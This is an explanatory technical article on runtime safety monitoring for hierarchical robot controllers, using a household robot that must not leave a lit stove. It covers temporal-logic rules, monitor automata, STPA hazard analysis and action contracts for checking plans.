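# Runtime safety monitoring for hierarchical robot controllers

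## How safe high-level actions can form an unsafe sequence

A robot that does household or factory work usually has two levels of control, an arrangement called hierarchical control. The upper level, the planner, chooses what to do next in coarse terms, such as going to the kitchen, opening the drawer or picking up the cup. The lower level carries out each action by sending new commands to the motors many times a second until the action is over. Runtime safety monitoring adds a runtime monitor, which reads a record of what the robot has done so far and reports, while the robot is still working, any safety rule the robot has broken or is close to breaking.

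Hierarchical robot controllers need a runtime safety monitor because a robot can start a fire by carrying out two high-level actions in the wrong order, even if each action has passed all its own tests.

### What a high-level action consists of

The standard description of a high-level action comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, named such an action an option and gave it three parts:

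$$o = \langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

The start set $I$ contains the states in which the robot may begin the option. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each motor-level action in each state. The termination condition $\beta$ gives the probability that the option ends in each state. In their example of opening a door, the start set holds the states in which a door is present, the policy has the robot reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. An option for docking with a battery charger might start only where the charger is in sight, and end when the robot has either docked or lost sight of the charger.

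Execution is a loop. The policy picks a motor action, the world moves to a new state, and the option either stops there with probability $\beta$ or continues. Along a given path of states, an option that begins at time $t$ therefore lasts exactly $k$ steps with probability

$$\beta(s_{t+k})\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\bigl(1-\beta(s_{t+j})\bigr).$$

The value of $k$ is not fixed in advance. The planner chooses a new option only when the last one ends, so it makes decisions at irregular intervals. For example, switching on a stove may take three seconds and walking to another room thirty. This kind of decision problem is usually called a semi-Markov decision process, the term used in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026). In an ordinary Markov decision process (the MDP of the 1999 title), the planner makes a decision at every time step.

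This timing matters for safety because the planner, in its basic form, makes no choices while an option runs. If danger arises two seconds into a thirty-second walk, the planner will not reconsider for another twenty-eight seconds. Sutton and his co-authors showed that, within the same framework, a robot can use what it learned in planning to interrupt options partway and do better than if it let each one finish. They interrupted options to earn more reward, but a monitor can do so to prevent harm.

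An option also has limited memory. It may keep track of its own run, for instance to give up after a time limit, but under the definition of Sutton and colleagues, its decisions may not depend on events from before it began. The robot's earlier actions can affect those decisions only through their effects on the present state.

### The same structure in working robots

Programmers who write the upper level by hand often use a behaviour tree, whose leaves are actions and conditions and whose inner nodes combine them. A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, and a fallback node tries them in order until one succeeds. At every tick, a signal passes down from the root, and each leaf it reaches returns "running", "success" or "failure". An action in the tree can be read as an option. A condition placed in front of the action serves as the start set, the action's controller is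 the policy, and a return of "success" or "failure" marks termination. Many trees also recheck their conditions at each tick, so they can abandon an action halfway, but they check only the conditions that the programmer thought to write.

In most of the prominent systems of 2025 and 2026, a learned model has replaced the hand-written upper level. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, observes the room, plans the steps, directs a second model and tracks progress until the task is done. The second model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which converts camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Parada says these tasks take several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers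 register the motor model, or a navigation program, as a tool that the vision-language model can call. The motor model has since reached version 2.5, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* keeps the same split between planning and motor control.

Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that humanoid robots under this control sorted loose parts into trays on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, in the exact sequence each vehicle needed, with a 96% success rate. The rate covers only task completion, so it would not change if a robot broke a safety rule while filling a tray correctly.

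Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, uses three control levels in its Helix 02 system. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, the top level plans, the middle one runs at 200 cycles a second, and the lowest corrects balance a thousand times a second. In the company's demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, an average of nearly 800 middle-level cycles per action. Figure AI did not disclose an error rate or how many attempts the film required, so the demonstration shows little beyond how long such sequences have become.

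*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) makes the link to options explicit. It treats the planner's instruction $l$ (say, "put the cup on the tray") as selecting the option, and the VLA as the policy inside it, written $\pi_{\text{VLA}}(a \mid o_t, l)$, where the motor action $a$ depends only on the current observation $o_t$ and the current instruction. A memory module feeds only the planner. The control loop has a termination condition but no equivalent of the start set, so the planner may issue any instruction at any moment. The design therefore lacks the natural place to write a condition such as "only when the stove is off", and the motor policy cannot make up for this because it sees only the present image.

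The planner's own memory may not be enough to prevent unsafe sequences. Hu and colleagues gave the planner one, three or five steps of history, or the whole episode, and its success rate hardly changed. They suspect that the model cannot extract useful information from the raw record. They measured task success and not obedience to rules, so this is only weak evidence about safety, but it gives no reason to rely on the planner to keep track of past actions.

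The termination condition needs care too, because it determines what a monitor can conclude when an action ends. Hu and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when control returns to the planner: a fixed timer, a detector that checks whether the robot has carried out the instruction, and a duration that the planner predicts when it gives the instruction. The detector performed well throughout, although in the main tests it had access to the simulator's internal state, which no real robot has. Predicted durations did worst, probably because a learned motor policy takes a different time on each run. Hu and colleagues recommend setting the timer to four to eight seconds. The message "stove_off has ended" means that the stove is probably off if the controller uses a detector, but only that some seconds have passed if it uses a timer.

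In some systems, subtasks have no clear end. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), a hierarchical robot model, the upper policy regenerates the subtask at every inference step, and the lower policy switches whenever the text changes. The form of the upper policy's output also varies between systems. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists subtasks in words, two-dimensional paths, goal images and mid-level motion commands. A monitor can check the words "go to the porch" against a rule about leaving the kitchen, but if it receives a goal image, another component must first recognise the porch.

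### The stove and the porch

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), a paper on predicting unsafe behaviour in AI agents, describes a household robot whose user says, "Prepare dinner while I answer the phone." The robot turns on the stove to boil water. While the water heats, it receives a second request to collect a package from the front porch. If the robot treats the two requests as separate tasks, it leaves the pot unattended. The paper's safety rule forbids the robot from being out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

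This report uses a simpler version from here on. The robot's four kinds of option are goto(room), stove_on, stove_off and fetch(parcel). The rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen while the stove is on. Without the ten-minute allowance, the rule is stricter than a sensible household would want, since it forbids even a ten-second trip to the hall, but whether the robot breaks it now depends only on the order of its actions.

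Consider two evenings:

- Evening A: goto(kitchen), stove_on, stove_off, goto(porch)
- Evening B: goto(kitchen), stove_on, goto(porch)

Both evenings end with the same option, goto(porch). The motor policy takes the same path through the same doorway, and the robot bumps into nothing. The walk is harmless on evening A but breaks the rule on evening B. A safety check that evaluates each option by itself and returns "allow" or "block" has to return the same result for goto(porch) on both evenings. If it returns "allow", it misses the violation on evening B. If it returns "block", the robot can never go to the porch and the parcel stays there. More testing of goto(porch) won't improve the check, because the option itself has no defect.

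Checking only the final state can also miss the danger. Suppose the robot switches on the stove, fetches the parcel, returns to the kitchen and switches the stove off. The parcel is now indoors, the stove is off and the robot is in the kitchen, just as if it had switched the stove off before leaving. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on verifiable robots, makes the same distinction with a robot that carries a book to a sofa. A goal about the final state can require the robot to be at the sofa, but it cannot require the robot to avoid a forbidden region on the way.

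In the mathematics of options, the state contains everything relevant, including whether the stove is on. A designer could therefore remove every stove-on state from the start set of goto(porch), and a check of that option alone would then catch the problem. This is good practice where the robot has a reliable stove sensor, but the designer has to do the same for every option that might leave the kitchen, including fetch(parcel), whose name mentions no room. A robot that works from camera images may also be facing the door with the stove behind it. Some rules concern facts that no sensor shows. If a robot must clean its gripper after handling raw chicken and before touching the salad, the gripper's appearance can't confirm that this happened, so something has to keep a record.

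The record can be small. With two rooms, the robot has five choices at each decision, so there are nearly ten million possible sequences of ten options, too many to test one by one. Judging any of them against the stove rule only requires knowing whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. A monitor automaton, a finite-state machine that engineers construct from the rule, carries this kind of information from one event to the next.

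Whether an action is safe can also depend on what happens next. Ascari and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light, which is safe at that moment but leaves too little room to stop if the light turns red. A monitor for such cases has to estimate what may follow, while the stove monitor only has to keep track of what came before.

### From event to intervention

The monitor takes events as input. An event is a recorded fact about execution, such as an option starting, ending or failing, or the robot entering a room. The trace is the ordered record of events so far. After each new event, the monitor updates its internal state and gives a verdict, which may trigger an intervention. On evening B, the steps run as follows.

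| Event | What the monitor then knows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The robot enters the kitchen | Stove off, robot in kitchen | Safe |
| stove_on ends and the burner is lit | Stove on, robot in kitchen | Safe so far |
| The planner proposes goto(porch) | Stove on, robot in kitchen, next option leaves the kitchen | In danger |
| The robot crosses the doorway | Stove on, robot outside | Rule broken |

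The monitor can prevent the violation only between the planner's proposal to leave the kitchen and the robot's passage through the doorway. Before the proposal, there is nothing to flag, because the robot is cooking in an occupied kitchen, as the user asked. After the robot passes through the doorway, the monitor can only report the violation, and walking back in does not undo it. A monitor that receives room changes but not the planner's proposals would therefore give its first warning too late.

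In Wang and colleagues' design, one part estimates the risk, and the robot's developer chooses how the robot responds to a warning. They mention halting the robot, alerting a person and having the planner find a safer course. In the dinner case, the robot could put off the parcel, switch the stove off remotely or ask someone for help. The right choice depends on the moment, because halting keeps the rule intact only if the robot is still at the stove. If it is already on the porch, halting leaves a burner lit in an empty kitchen.

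### Before the plan, during it, and before deployment

Runtime monitoring is one of three stages at which safety can be checked. The easiest is just before the robot moves, when correcting the plan takes only a little computation. If the planner produces a complete sequence of high-level actions, a program can check the sequence and reject it if the robot would leave the kitchen with the stove on.

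A plan check needs a complete plan, however, and one may not be available. In the dinner case, the first plan, to cook dinner, breaks no rule. The parcel request arrives later and produces a second plan, fetch(parcel), which also passes if the checker starts from an empty record. To catch the problem, the checker would have to start from the current trace, which is already part of the monitor's job. A system like *τ0-VLA*, which regenerates its subtask at each step, may never produce a complete list to check. Even a correct list describes only what the options are supposed to do. If the list includes stove_off but the robot's finger slips from the knob, the burner stays lit even though the plan passed the check.

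Checking during execution deals with what happens in the run, including late requests and slipping fingers, provided that the events reported to the monitor are accurate, which is not guaranteed. Hansen and Xu call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest problems in robotics. In DeepMind's own evaluation, the planner placed video frames in the correct one of five stages of progress 57.4% of the time. It did much better at finding the moment of a key event, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. A monitor also observes only the run in progress and can act only in the time that run allows.

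Engineers can also check the rule before deployment, by trying to prove that no run will break it. For the stove, they would write a mathematical model of the house, the options and the planner, and show that no sequence the planner can produce takes the robot through the doorway while the stove is on. The proof would cover situations that nobody has thought of, but it applies to the real robot only if the model is accurate. Quartey notes that formal methods can construct behaviour that satisfies a requirement "under a given model", and that learned policies provide only weak guarantees about what will happen. If stove_off always works in the model but sometimes fails in the kitchen, the robot can still walk out to the porch with the burner lit, even though the proof is valid.

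## Turning a safety rule into a monitor

Before a monitor can track the stove, someone has to decide that leaving it unattended is dangerous enough to need a rule, and then write that rule precisely enough for a program to check.

### From a loss to a rule

Research on runtime monitoring has focused on how to check a rule once it exists. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) point out that most frameworks assume an earlier safety analysis has settled what to check. They do this analysis using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from unacceptable losses and works back to the commands that could cause them.

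For the household robot, one such loss is a kitchen fire, and the hazard that leads to it is a lit burner with no one near it. The analyst takes each command the controller can issue and asks whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or ends it at the wrong time. If the controller never gives stove_off, the burner could still be lit after dinner. If it ends stove_off too soon, the robot could let go of the knob before the flame is out. The controller could also issue commands in the wrong order, with goto(porch) between stove_on and stove_off.

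The analyst then looks for causes. The planner may have lost track of the stove, stove_off may have wrongly reported success, or a message about the burner may have arrived late. For each cause, the analyst derives a constraint on one component and turns it into a property that a monitor can check. A single hazard can therefore require several monitors in different parts of the robot.

Gautham and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. When the braking controller slows the car, it sends a status signal to the speed controller, which should then release the throttle. The researchers corrupted the signal, so the car braked and accelerated at once. After four seconds the gap to the obstacle had shrunk to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. A monitor on the braking controller, which checked that the status was non-zero whenever the car was slowing hard,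 caught the fault well before that. Monitors on the speed controller and the network missed it because the fault changed neither the speed controller's logic nor the network traffic. The simulation is good evidence that placement matters, but the researchers chose the fault and wrote the monitors from the same analysis, so it can't reliably show how many unforeseen faults such monitors would catch.

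A machine can also break a rule without coming near a hazard. In an earlier simulation of emergency braking, Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues (2020) fed the controller false velocity readings (*Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems*). A monitor with a limit on how fast the velocity could change raised an alarm, but the controller compensated and the gap hardly changed. Unlike an alarm from the stove rule, which is a reason to stop the robot, this kind of alarm is a reason to check the sensor.

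*Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025), a dissertation on monitoring drones, sorts rules by how much of the machine and its work they cover. Aviation standards already distinguish the single item, the system of related items and the whole aircraft. Schirmer adds two higher levels, the mission and the operation. His classification can be applied fairly easily to a household robot.

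| Level | Schirmer's example for an aircraft | A household counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The laser range sensor gives a valid reading every second | The burner sensor gives a reading every second |
| System | Acceleration over one second matches the change in velocity | Wheel rotation matches the movement that the camera shows |
| Aircraft | The altimeter shows a climb within a second of the command | The flame goes out within three seconds of the stove_off command |
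| Mission | The aircraft reaches point G by way of A and then B | The robot fetches the parcel and then puts it on the hall table |
| Operation | The aircraft lands within 30 seconds if an emergency helicopter enters the airspace | The robot never leaves the kitchen while the stove is on |

The stove rule belongs at the operation level because it applies whatever task the robot has. It also depends on the levels below. If stove_off completes but the flame keeps burning, the stove rule's monitor will let the robot leave, and only the rule about the flame will catch the mistake.

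### Writing the stove rule in temporal logic

A person can follow the rule "Don't leave the kitchen while the stove is on", but a program needs a definition of exactly which events count as the stove going on and off. Engineers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about order, which they also use to generate controllers. As Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, statements such as "the robot is in the lab" that are either true or false at a given step. LTL has the ordinary operators "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "if ... then" ($\rightarrow$), as well as operators that refer to later steps.

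| Formula | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ | next | $\varphi$ holds at the next step |
| $F\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step |
| $G\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | until | $\psi$ holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that |

Only $X$ and $U$ are basic. $F\varphi$ is short for $\textit{true}\;U\,\varphi$, and $G\varphi$ for $\neg F\neg\varphi$.

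The order of the symbols in a formula can change what it requires. Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that must keep off an epoxy floor, and write this requirement as $\neg G\,\textit{epoxy}$. That formula means "not always on the epoxy", so a robot could satisfy it by stepping off the floor once. The correct formula is $G\,\neg\textit{epoxy}$, which means "always off the epoxy". Specialists made this mistake in a tutorial, so an engineer should test every new rule on a few traces whose correct verdicts are obvious.

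In the stove monitor's trace, each step is one event. Let *on* be true when stove_on starts, *off* when stove_off completes, and *leave* when the robot goes out of the kitchen. The rule is then

$$G\bigl(\textit{on} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{leave}\;\,W\;\textit{off})\bigr).$$

In words, whenever stove_on starts, the robot does not leave the kitchen before stove_off has completed. The operator $W$ ("weak until") is like $U$, except that its second argument need never become true. The formula $\varphi\,W\,\psi$ is short for $(\varphi\,U\,\psi)\vee G\varphi$. Using $U$ instead would also require the robot to switch the stove off eventually, which is a separate property and much harder to monitor.

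The rule counts the stove as on from the start of stove_on until stove_off completes, because the burner may be lit at any point in between. This occasionally restricts the robot unnecessarily. For example, if stove_on fails before the burner lights, the robot still has to run stove_off before it may leave.

### The three-state automaton

A monitor for this rule needs three states. In Off, the robot may go anywhere. In On, it must stay in the kitchen. In Bad, it has broken the rule.

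| Current state | stove_on starts | stove_off completes | Robot leaves the kitchen | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Off | Off | Off |
| On | On | Off | Bad | On |
| Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The monitor starts in Off and looks up one cell of the table at each event. On evening A the robot switches the stove off before it goes to the porch, and on evening B it does not.

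| Evening A | State after the event | Evening B | State after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(kitchen) starts | Off | goto(kitchen) starts | Off |
| goto(kitchen) completes | Off | goto(kitchen) completes | Off |
| stove_on starts | On | stove_on starts | On |
| stove_on completes | On | stove_on completes | On |
| stove_off starts | On | goto(porch) starts | On |
| stove_off completes | Off | Robot leaves the kitchen | Bad |
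| goto(porch) starts | Off | goto(porch) completes | Bad |
| Robot leaves the kitchen | Off | | |
| goto(porch) completes | Off | | |

The automaton treats the two departures from the kitchen differently because it is in a different state each time, and that state is its only record of earlier events.

LTL describes infinite traces, while a monitor only ever has a finite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with the mismatch by allowing three verdicts. For a finite trace $u$ and a rule $\varphi$,

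$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{false} & \text{if no infinite continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\ \text{true} & \text{if every infinite continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A trace with the verdict "false" is a bad prefix, and one with the verdict "true" is a good prefix. Evening B becomes a bad prefix when the robot leaves the kitchen. A rule is a safety property if every infinite trace that violates it begins with a bad prefix.

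Evening A ends with "inconclusive", which means only that the robot has not broken the rule yet. Tomorrow it could light the stove and walk out. The stove rule has no good prefixes, so its monitor can never return "true".

A monitor can permanently confirm that some other rules hold. Bauer and colleagues give an example from C++ programs, where no thread should start before initialisation has finished, written as $\neg\textit{spawn}\;U\,\textit{init}$. This monitor also has three states, but one of them returns "true". Once initialisation has finished without an early thread, the rule holds whatever happens next and monitoring can stop.

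The states Off and On give the same verdict, but in On the robot is one event away from a violation. A component that decides whether to intervene therefore needs the state as well as the verdict. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) notes that a monitor that has reached "true" or "false" can never leave that state. Someone has to reset the stove monitor after a violation, or it will stay in Bad and miss the next one.

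An engineer can draw the stove automaton by hand. For longer formulas, Bauer and colleagues give a mechanical procedure that translates the rule and its negation into two automata that read infinite traces. It marks the states in each automaton from which an acceptable infinite future is still possible. If a finite trace leads to no marked state in the automaton for the rule, the verdict is "false". If it leads to no marked state in the automaton for the negation, the verdict is "true". The procedure then merges the two automata into one machine, in which each event leads from the current state to exactly one next state, and reduces it to as few states as possible. The resulting monitor reports a violation at the first event after which no continuation could satisfy the rule.

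### Rules that need a deadline

Suppose the household also wants the robot to switch the stove off eventually, a rule written as $F\,\textit{off}$. No finite trace can violate this rule. Even if the stove has been burning for a week, the rule holds if the next event is the completion of stove_off. The same argument works for a trace of any length, so the rule has no bad prefix and its monitor can never raise an alarm.

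The version that covers every use of the stove, $G(\textit{on}\rightarrow F\,\textit{off})$, is harder to monitor because the robot may light the stove again, so the monitor can't even confirm success. Bauer and colleagues call a trace an ugly prefix if no further events could lead to "true" or "false", and they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. For this rule, every trace is an ugly prefix, including the empty one, so the monitor has a single state that always returns "inconclusive".

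Such rules are common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a public collection of specifications, and 43 of the monitors consisted of that single useless state (a later passage in the article gives 44). An engineer who skips this check could easily deploy a monitor that can't report anything.

A trace can have an inconclusive verdict without being ugly, a distinction that *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) makes explicitly. The stove rule's monitor may return "inconclusive" for years, but it can still reach Bad at any time, because the robot can always light the stove and walk out.

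Schirmer describes adding the verdicts "presumably true" and "presumably false" as a partial remedy for unmonitorable rules. The monitor returns "presumably false" while a request is waiting for its response. For the stove, it would return this from the first second of cooking, so the verdict would be little use as an alarm.

A deadline works better. The formula

$$G\bigl(\textit{on} \rightarrow F_{[0,\,10\text{ min}]}\,\textit{off}\bigr)$$

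requires the robot to complete stove_off within ten minutes of starting stove_on. Once ten minutes have passed without it, no later event can repair the violation, so the rule has bad prefixes and is a safety property. Formulas of this kind belong to metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL.

To monitor the deadline, the automaton needs a clock. When stove_on starts in Off, the automaton moves to On and sets the clock to zero. It returns to Off if stove_off completes within ten minutes, and otherwise moves to Bad. A second stove_on must not reset the clock, or the robot could postpone the deadline indefinitely by turning the knob every nine minutes. The monitor also needs its own timer, because no event arrives when the deadline passes.

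Wang and colleagues' dinner rule limits the robot's absence to ten minutes while the stove is on. This rule needs a different clock, which starts when the robot leaves the kitchen, and a fourth automaton state for "stove on, robot away". If the robot returns in time, the automaton goes back to On. Bauer and colleagues extend their procedure to timed rules in general and find the construction considerably more complicated. A monitor can easily measure the time since an event, but some rules refer to the time until an event, which it cannot measure in advance.

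### Rules about continuous quantities

If the household wants frying oil to stay below 200°C, a monitor that receives only "too hot" or "not too hot" can't warn that the oil is approaching the limit. Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly with measurements such as the oil's temperature. Its basic statements have the form $\mu(x)\ge 0$, where $\mu$ calculates a number from the robot's sensor values $x$. For the oil, $\mu(x) = 200 - T$, where $T$ is the temperature in °C. STL also puts time intervals on its temporal operators.

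Besides a verdict, STL gives each rule a robustness score $\rho$, which measures how far the signal is from breaking the rule or how badly it has broken it. The score of a basic statement is $\mu$ itself. "Always" takes the worst score in the interval $I$, and "eventually" takes the best:

$$\rho_{G_I\varphi}(x,t)=\min_{t'\in t+I}\rho_\varphi(x,t'), \qquad \rho_{F_I\varphi}(x,t)=\max_{t'\in t+I}\rho_\varphi(x,t').$$

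If the thermometer reads 150, 180 and 195 degrees, the margins are 50, 20 and 5, and the score of "always below 200" is 5. A further reading of 205 lowers the score to −5, and cooling the pan afterwards does not raise it. For the rule "the oil reaches 160 degrees within five minutes", readings of 90, 130 and 150 give −10 so far, but the score can still improve until the five minutes are up. A monitor that reads a signal as it arrives therefore has only a provisional score. Schirmer mentions a method by Deshmukh and colleagues that calculates the lowest and highest final scores still possible.

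STL scores "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" by the smaller of their two scores, which can mislead when the scores have different units. For a rule about oil temperature and distance from a knife, this might mean comparing five degrees with 0.3 metres. Unless the engineer rescales both quantities, the smaller number is a poor guide to which danger is nearer.

A score can also let the stove monitor warn earlier. If the robot walks out while the stove is on, its distance from the doorway shrinks from three metres to zero, so the score falls before the automaton reaches Bad. But a robot chopping onions beside the door has the same low score as one about to leave. To distinguish between them, the monitor needs the planner's current command as input.

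### The cost of many rules

Suppose an engineer writes rules of the same form as the stove rule for the oven, the iron, the bath tap and so on, $n$ in all. If each rule has its own automaton, every event requires $n$ updates, each a single table lookup. Merging the automata into one reduces this to one update per event, but the merged automaton must have a state for each combination of appliances that are on or off, up to $2^n$ states in addition to Bad. For twenty rules, separate automata need twenty lookups per event, while the merged automaton can have more than a million states.

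Separate automata are usually the better choice, since twenty lookups take a computer almost no time and you can tell which rule was broken from which automaton reaches Bad. But they can miss a conflict between rules. Suppose another rule, $G(\textit{alarm}\rightarrow X\,\textit{leave})$, requires that when the smoke alarm sounds, the robot's next event is to leave the kitchen. If the alarm sounds while the stove is on, the robot breaks the stove rule by leaving and the alarm rule by doing anything else. At that point both monitors still return "inconclusive", while a merged automaton would already be in Bad.

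The verdict on a pair of rules therefore does not follow from the verdicts on each rule. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) nevertheless shows how to build the meaning of a compound rule from its parts, using sets of infinite traces and the prefixes that settle them instead of verdicts alone. The practical course is to check a robot's rules for such conflicts before deployment, when there is time to decide whether the alarm or the stove takes priority.

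A single complicated formula can also produce a very large monitor. In the worst case, the number of states grows as $2^{2^n}$, where $n$ is now the length of the formula. In practice, Bauer and colleagues found that the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula for the 54 specifications that produced useful monitors.

### Giving the verdict before the option starts

Gautham and colleagues call detection "in-time" if it leaves time to prevent an accident. Suppose the robot reaches the kitchen doorway four seconds into a thirty-second walk to the porch. A monitor that receives an event only when an option ends would report the violation twenty-six seconds late. To be in time, the monitor must give its verdict when the planner requests goto(porch).

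The three-state automaton can do this without a new rule. When the planner requests an option, the monitor makes a copy of its current state and runs the copy through the events that the option would produce. For goto(porch), these are the start of the option, the robot's exit from the kitchen and the option's completion. In general, if $q$ is the current state, $\delta(q,e)$ the state after a sequence of events $e$, and $E(o)$ the set of event sequences that option $o$ may produce, the monitor warns against $o$ when

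$$\delta(q,e)=\text{Bad}\quad\text{for some } e\in E(o).$$

The monitor only has to check the last state of each sequence, because the automaton never leaves Bad. On evening B, the copy goes from On to Bad, so the monitor warns against the walk. On evening A, the copy stays in Off, so the monitor allows the walk.

The real state changes only when real events arrive. If the monitor treated a request as though the robot had left, a single blocked request would put it in Bad even though the robot had never moved. Because the monitor tests requests on a copy of its state, it stays in On. The robot can then run stove_off, and the planner can repeat the request.

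Deadlines also require looking ahead. If stove_off takes fifteen seconds and the robot has not started it by nine minutes and fifty seconds, the violation is already unavoidable, but the clock automaton will not reach Bad for another ten seconds. The engineer can add an earlier warning, set at ten minutes minus the longest time stove_off may take.

A monitor that checks each option when it is requested still needs to check each event. The request check relies on a correct list of what the option may do, and the robot may still depart from that list, for example by going through the wrong door on its way to the kitchen table. The event check detects such a departure too late to prevent it, and only if it appears in the trace.

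### Hazards without a rule

Suppose the robot stays in the kitchen, as the rule requires, but lays a tea towel over the lit burner. The stove automaton remains in On and returns "inconclusive", as it does when the robot is cooking properly. If no other rule mentions towels or burners, the monitor's output is the same in both cases. Adding states, clocks or robustness scores to the monitor for the stove rule would not help, because the robot has not broken that rule.

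Only a better set of rules can close such a gap. With STPA, the analyst asks the same questions about every command, which makes an omission less likely. Gautham and colleagues also inject faults in simulation and use the results to refine their constraints. Language models can now draft rules as well. But people still write the list of losses and the description of what the robot can do that STPA starts from. If neither includes anything about putting cloth on a hot surface, the analysis will produce no rule for the towel.

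## Knowing what each high-level action did

Even a well-written rule fails if the trace is wrong. The stove monitor will let the robot leave a lit burner unattended if the monitor's description of fetch(parcel) omits the trip out of the kitchen, or if it receives "stove_off completes" while the flame is still burning.

### Events that an action's name leaves out

Suppose that on evening B the planner requests fetch(parcel) instead of goto(porch). If $E(o)$, the monitor's list of what the option may do, contains only "fetch(parcel) starts" and "fetch(parcel) completes", the monitor approves the request and the robot walks out of the kitchen.

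Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, give a similar example in which someone asks a robot to go to a hall. The plan is the single action goto(hall), but the shortest route crosses a construction area that a safety rule forbids the robot to enter. A monitor that reads only the plan accepts the plan because it doesn't mention the construction area.

The proposed remedy is an action contract, which states every event sequence that one high-level action may produce from a given starting place. The contract is defined on a map whose nodes are regions and whose edges are the moves the robot can make. The contract for `goto` contains every route the navigation software may choose. The contract for `inspect` includes a drive to the object only if the software's documentation lists that drive as part of the action. If nobody knows what an action does in some situation, the contract must allow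 for the worst case, or the situation remains unresolved.

A contract therefore supplies $E(o)$, which now depends on where the robot is when $o$ starts. For example, the contract for fetch(parcel) includes leaving the kitchen if the action starts there, but not if it starts in the hall.

The contract also has to cover all the routes the robot might take, because checking only the most likely one can miss an unsafe route. In one test case, two routes to the goal were equally short. The software normally selected the safe one, but the other crossed the forbidden region. Checking only the usual route would have approved a plan that the robot could still carry out unsafely.

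### Searching the routes against the rule

GARV takes a map, a plan, the contracts and a monitor automaton, and searches every reachable combination of the robot's location $v$, the monitor's state $q$ and the position $i$ in the plan. Each step of the search follows one move allowed by the current action's contract and updates the monitor with the event that move produces. When an action finishes, $i$ increases by one.

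Suppose the kitchen has two doors to the hall, and the shortest route from the stove to the table goes out through one door and back in through the other. A longer route stays in the kitchen, past the sink and the fridge. The plan is stove_on, then goto(table), and neither action name refers to the hall.

| Move | Location | Monitor state | Plan position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Stove | Off | 1 |
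| Robot runs stove_on | Stove | On | 2 |
| goto(table), short way: robot enters the hall | Hall | Bad | 2 |
| goto(table), long way: robot passes the sink | Sink | On | 2 |
| Robot passes the fridge | Fridge | On | 2 |
| Robot reaches the table | Table | On | 3 (finished) |

GARV can return three main kinds of result. If the plan can finish and no permitted route reaches Bad, it returns a certificate. If some route does reach Bad, it can return that route as a counterexample, which here is the step into the hall. If the navigation software also accepts instructions about which route to take, GARV instead looks for the cheapest safe route that keeps the planner's actions and their end points. In this example it would send the robot past the sink. (It reports a plan as infeasible if the contracts offer no way to finish it at all.)

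The search stays small because it merges routes. Two routes that reach the same region with the monitor in the same state and the plan at the same point have identical futures, so the search needs to explore only one of them from there. With $|V|$ regions, $|Q|$ monitor states and $m$ actions, it visits at most

$$|V|\,|Q|\,(m+1)$$

combinations, where the extra one stands for the finished plan. For 100 regions, the stove monitor's three states and a plan of four actions, that is $100 \times 3 \times 5 = 1{,}500$. The bound leaves out the work of building the map and writing the contracts, which is probably the larger job.

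Das and colleagues prove that a certificate is correct under two conditions. The contracts must include every sequence of events that the real actions can produce on the map, and the monitor must recognise exactly the bad prefixes of the rule. A new doorway missing from the map would invalidate a certificate. A counterexample shows a real danger only if the contracts are also exact, since a contract that lists impossible routes will produce impossible violations. A safe route guarantees something about the robot only if the robot has to follow it.

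### How well the contracts worked in tests

Das and colleagues first ran 28 cases with hand-written maps, plans and rules. In 12 cases, they placed a forbidden region that the plan did not mention. The monitor accepted all 12 plans as written and rejected them all once the contracts had filled in the missing events. The other 16 cases were controls, 14 safe and two openly unsafe, and the monitor gave the expected verdict on each. Because the researchers deliberately hid the 12 hazards, the result shows that the method works as designed but does not show how often hazards go unmentioned in real plans.

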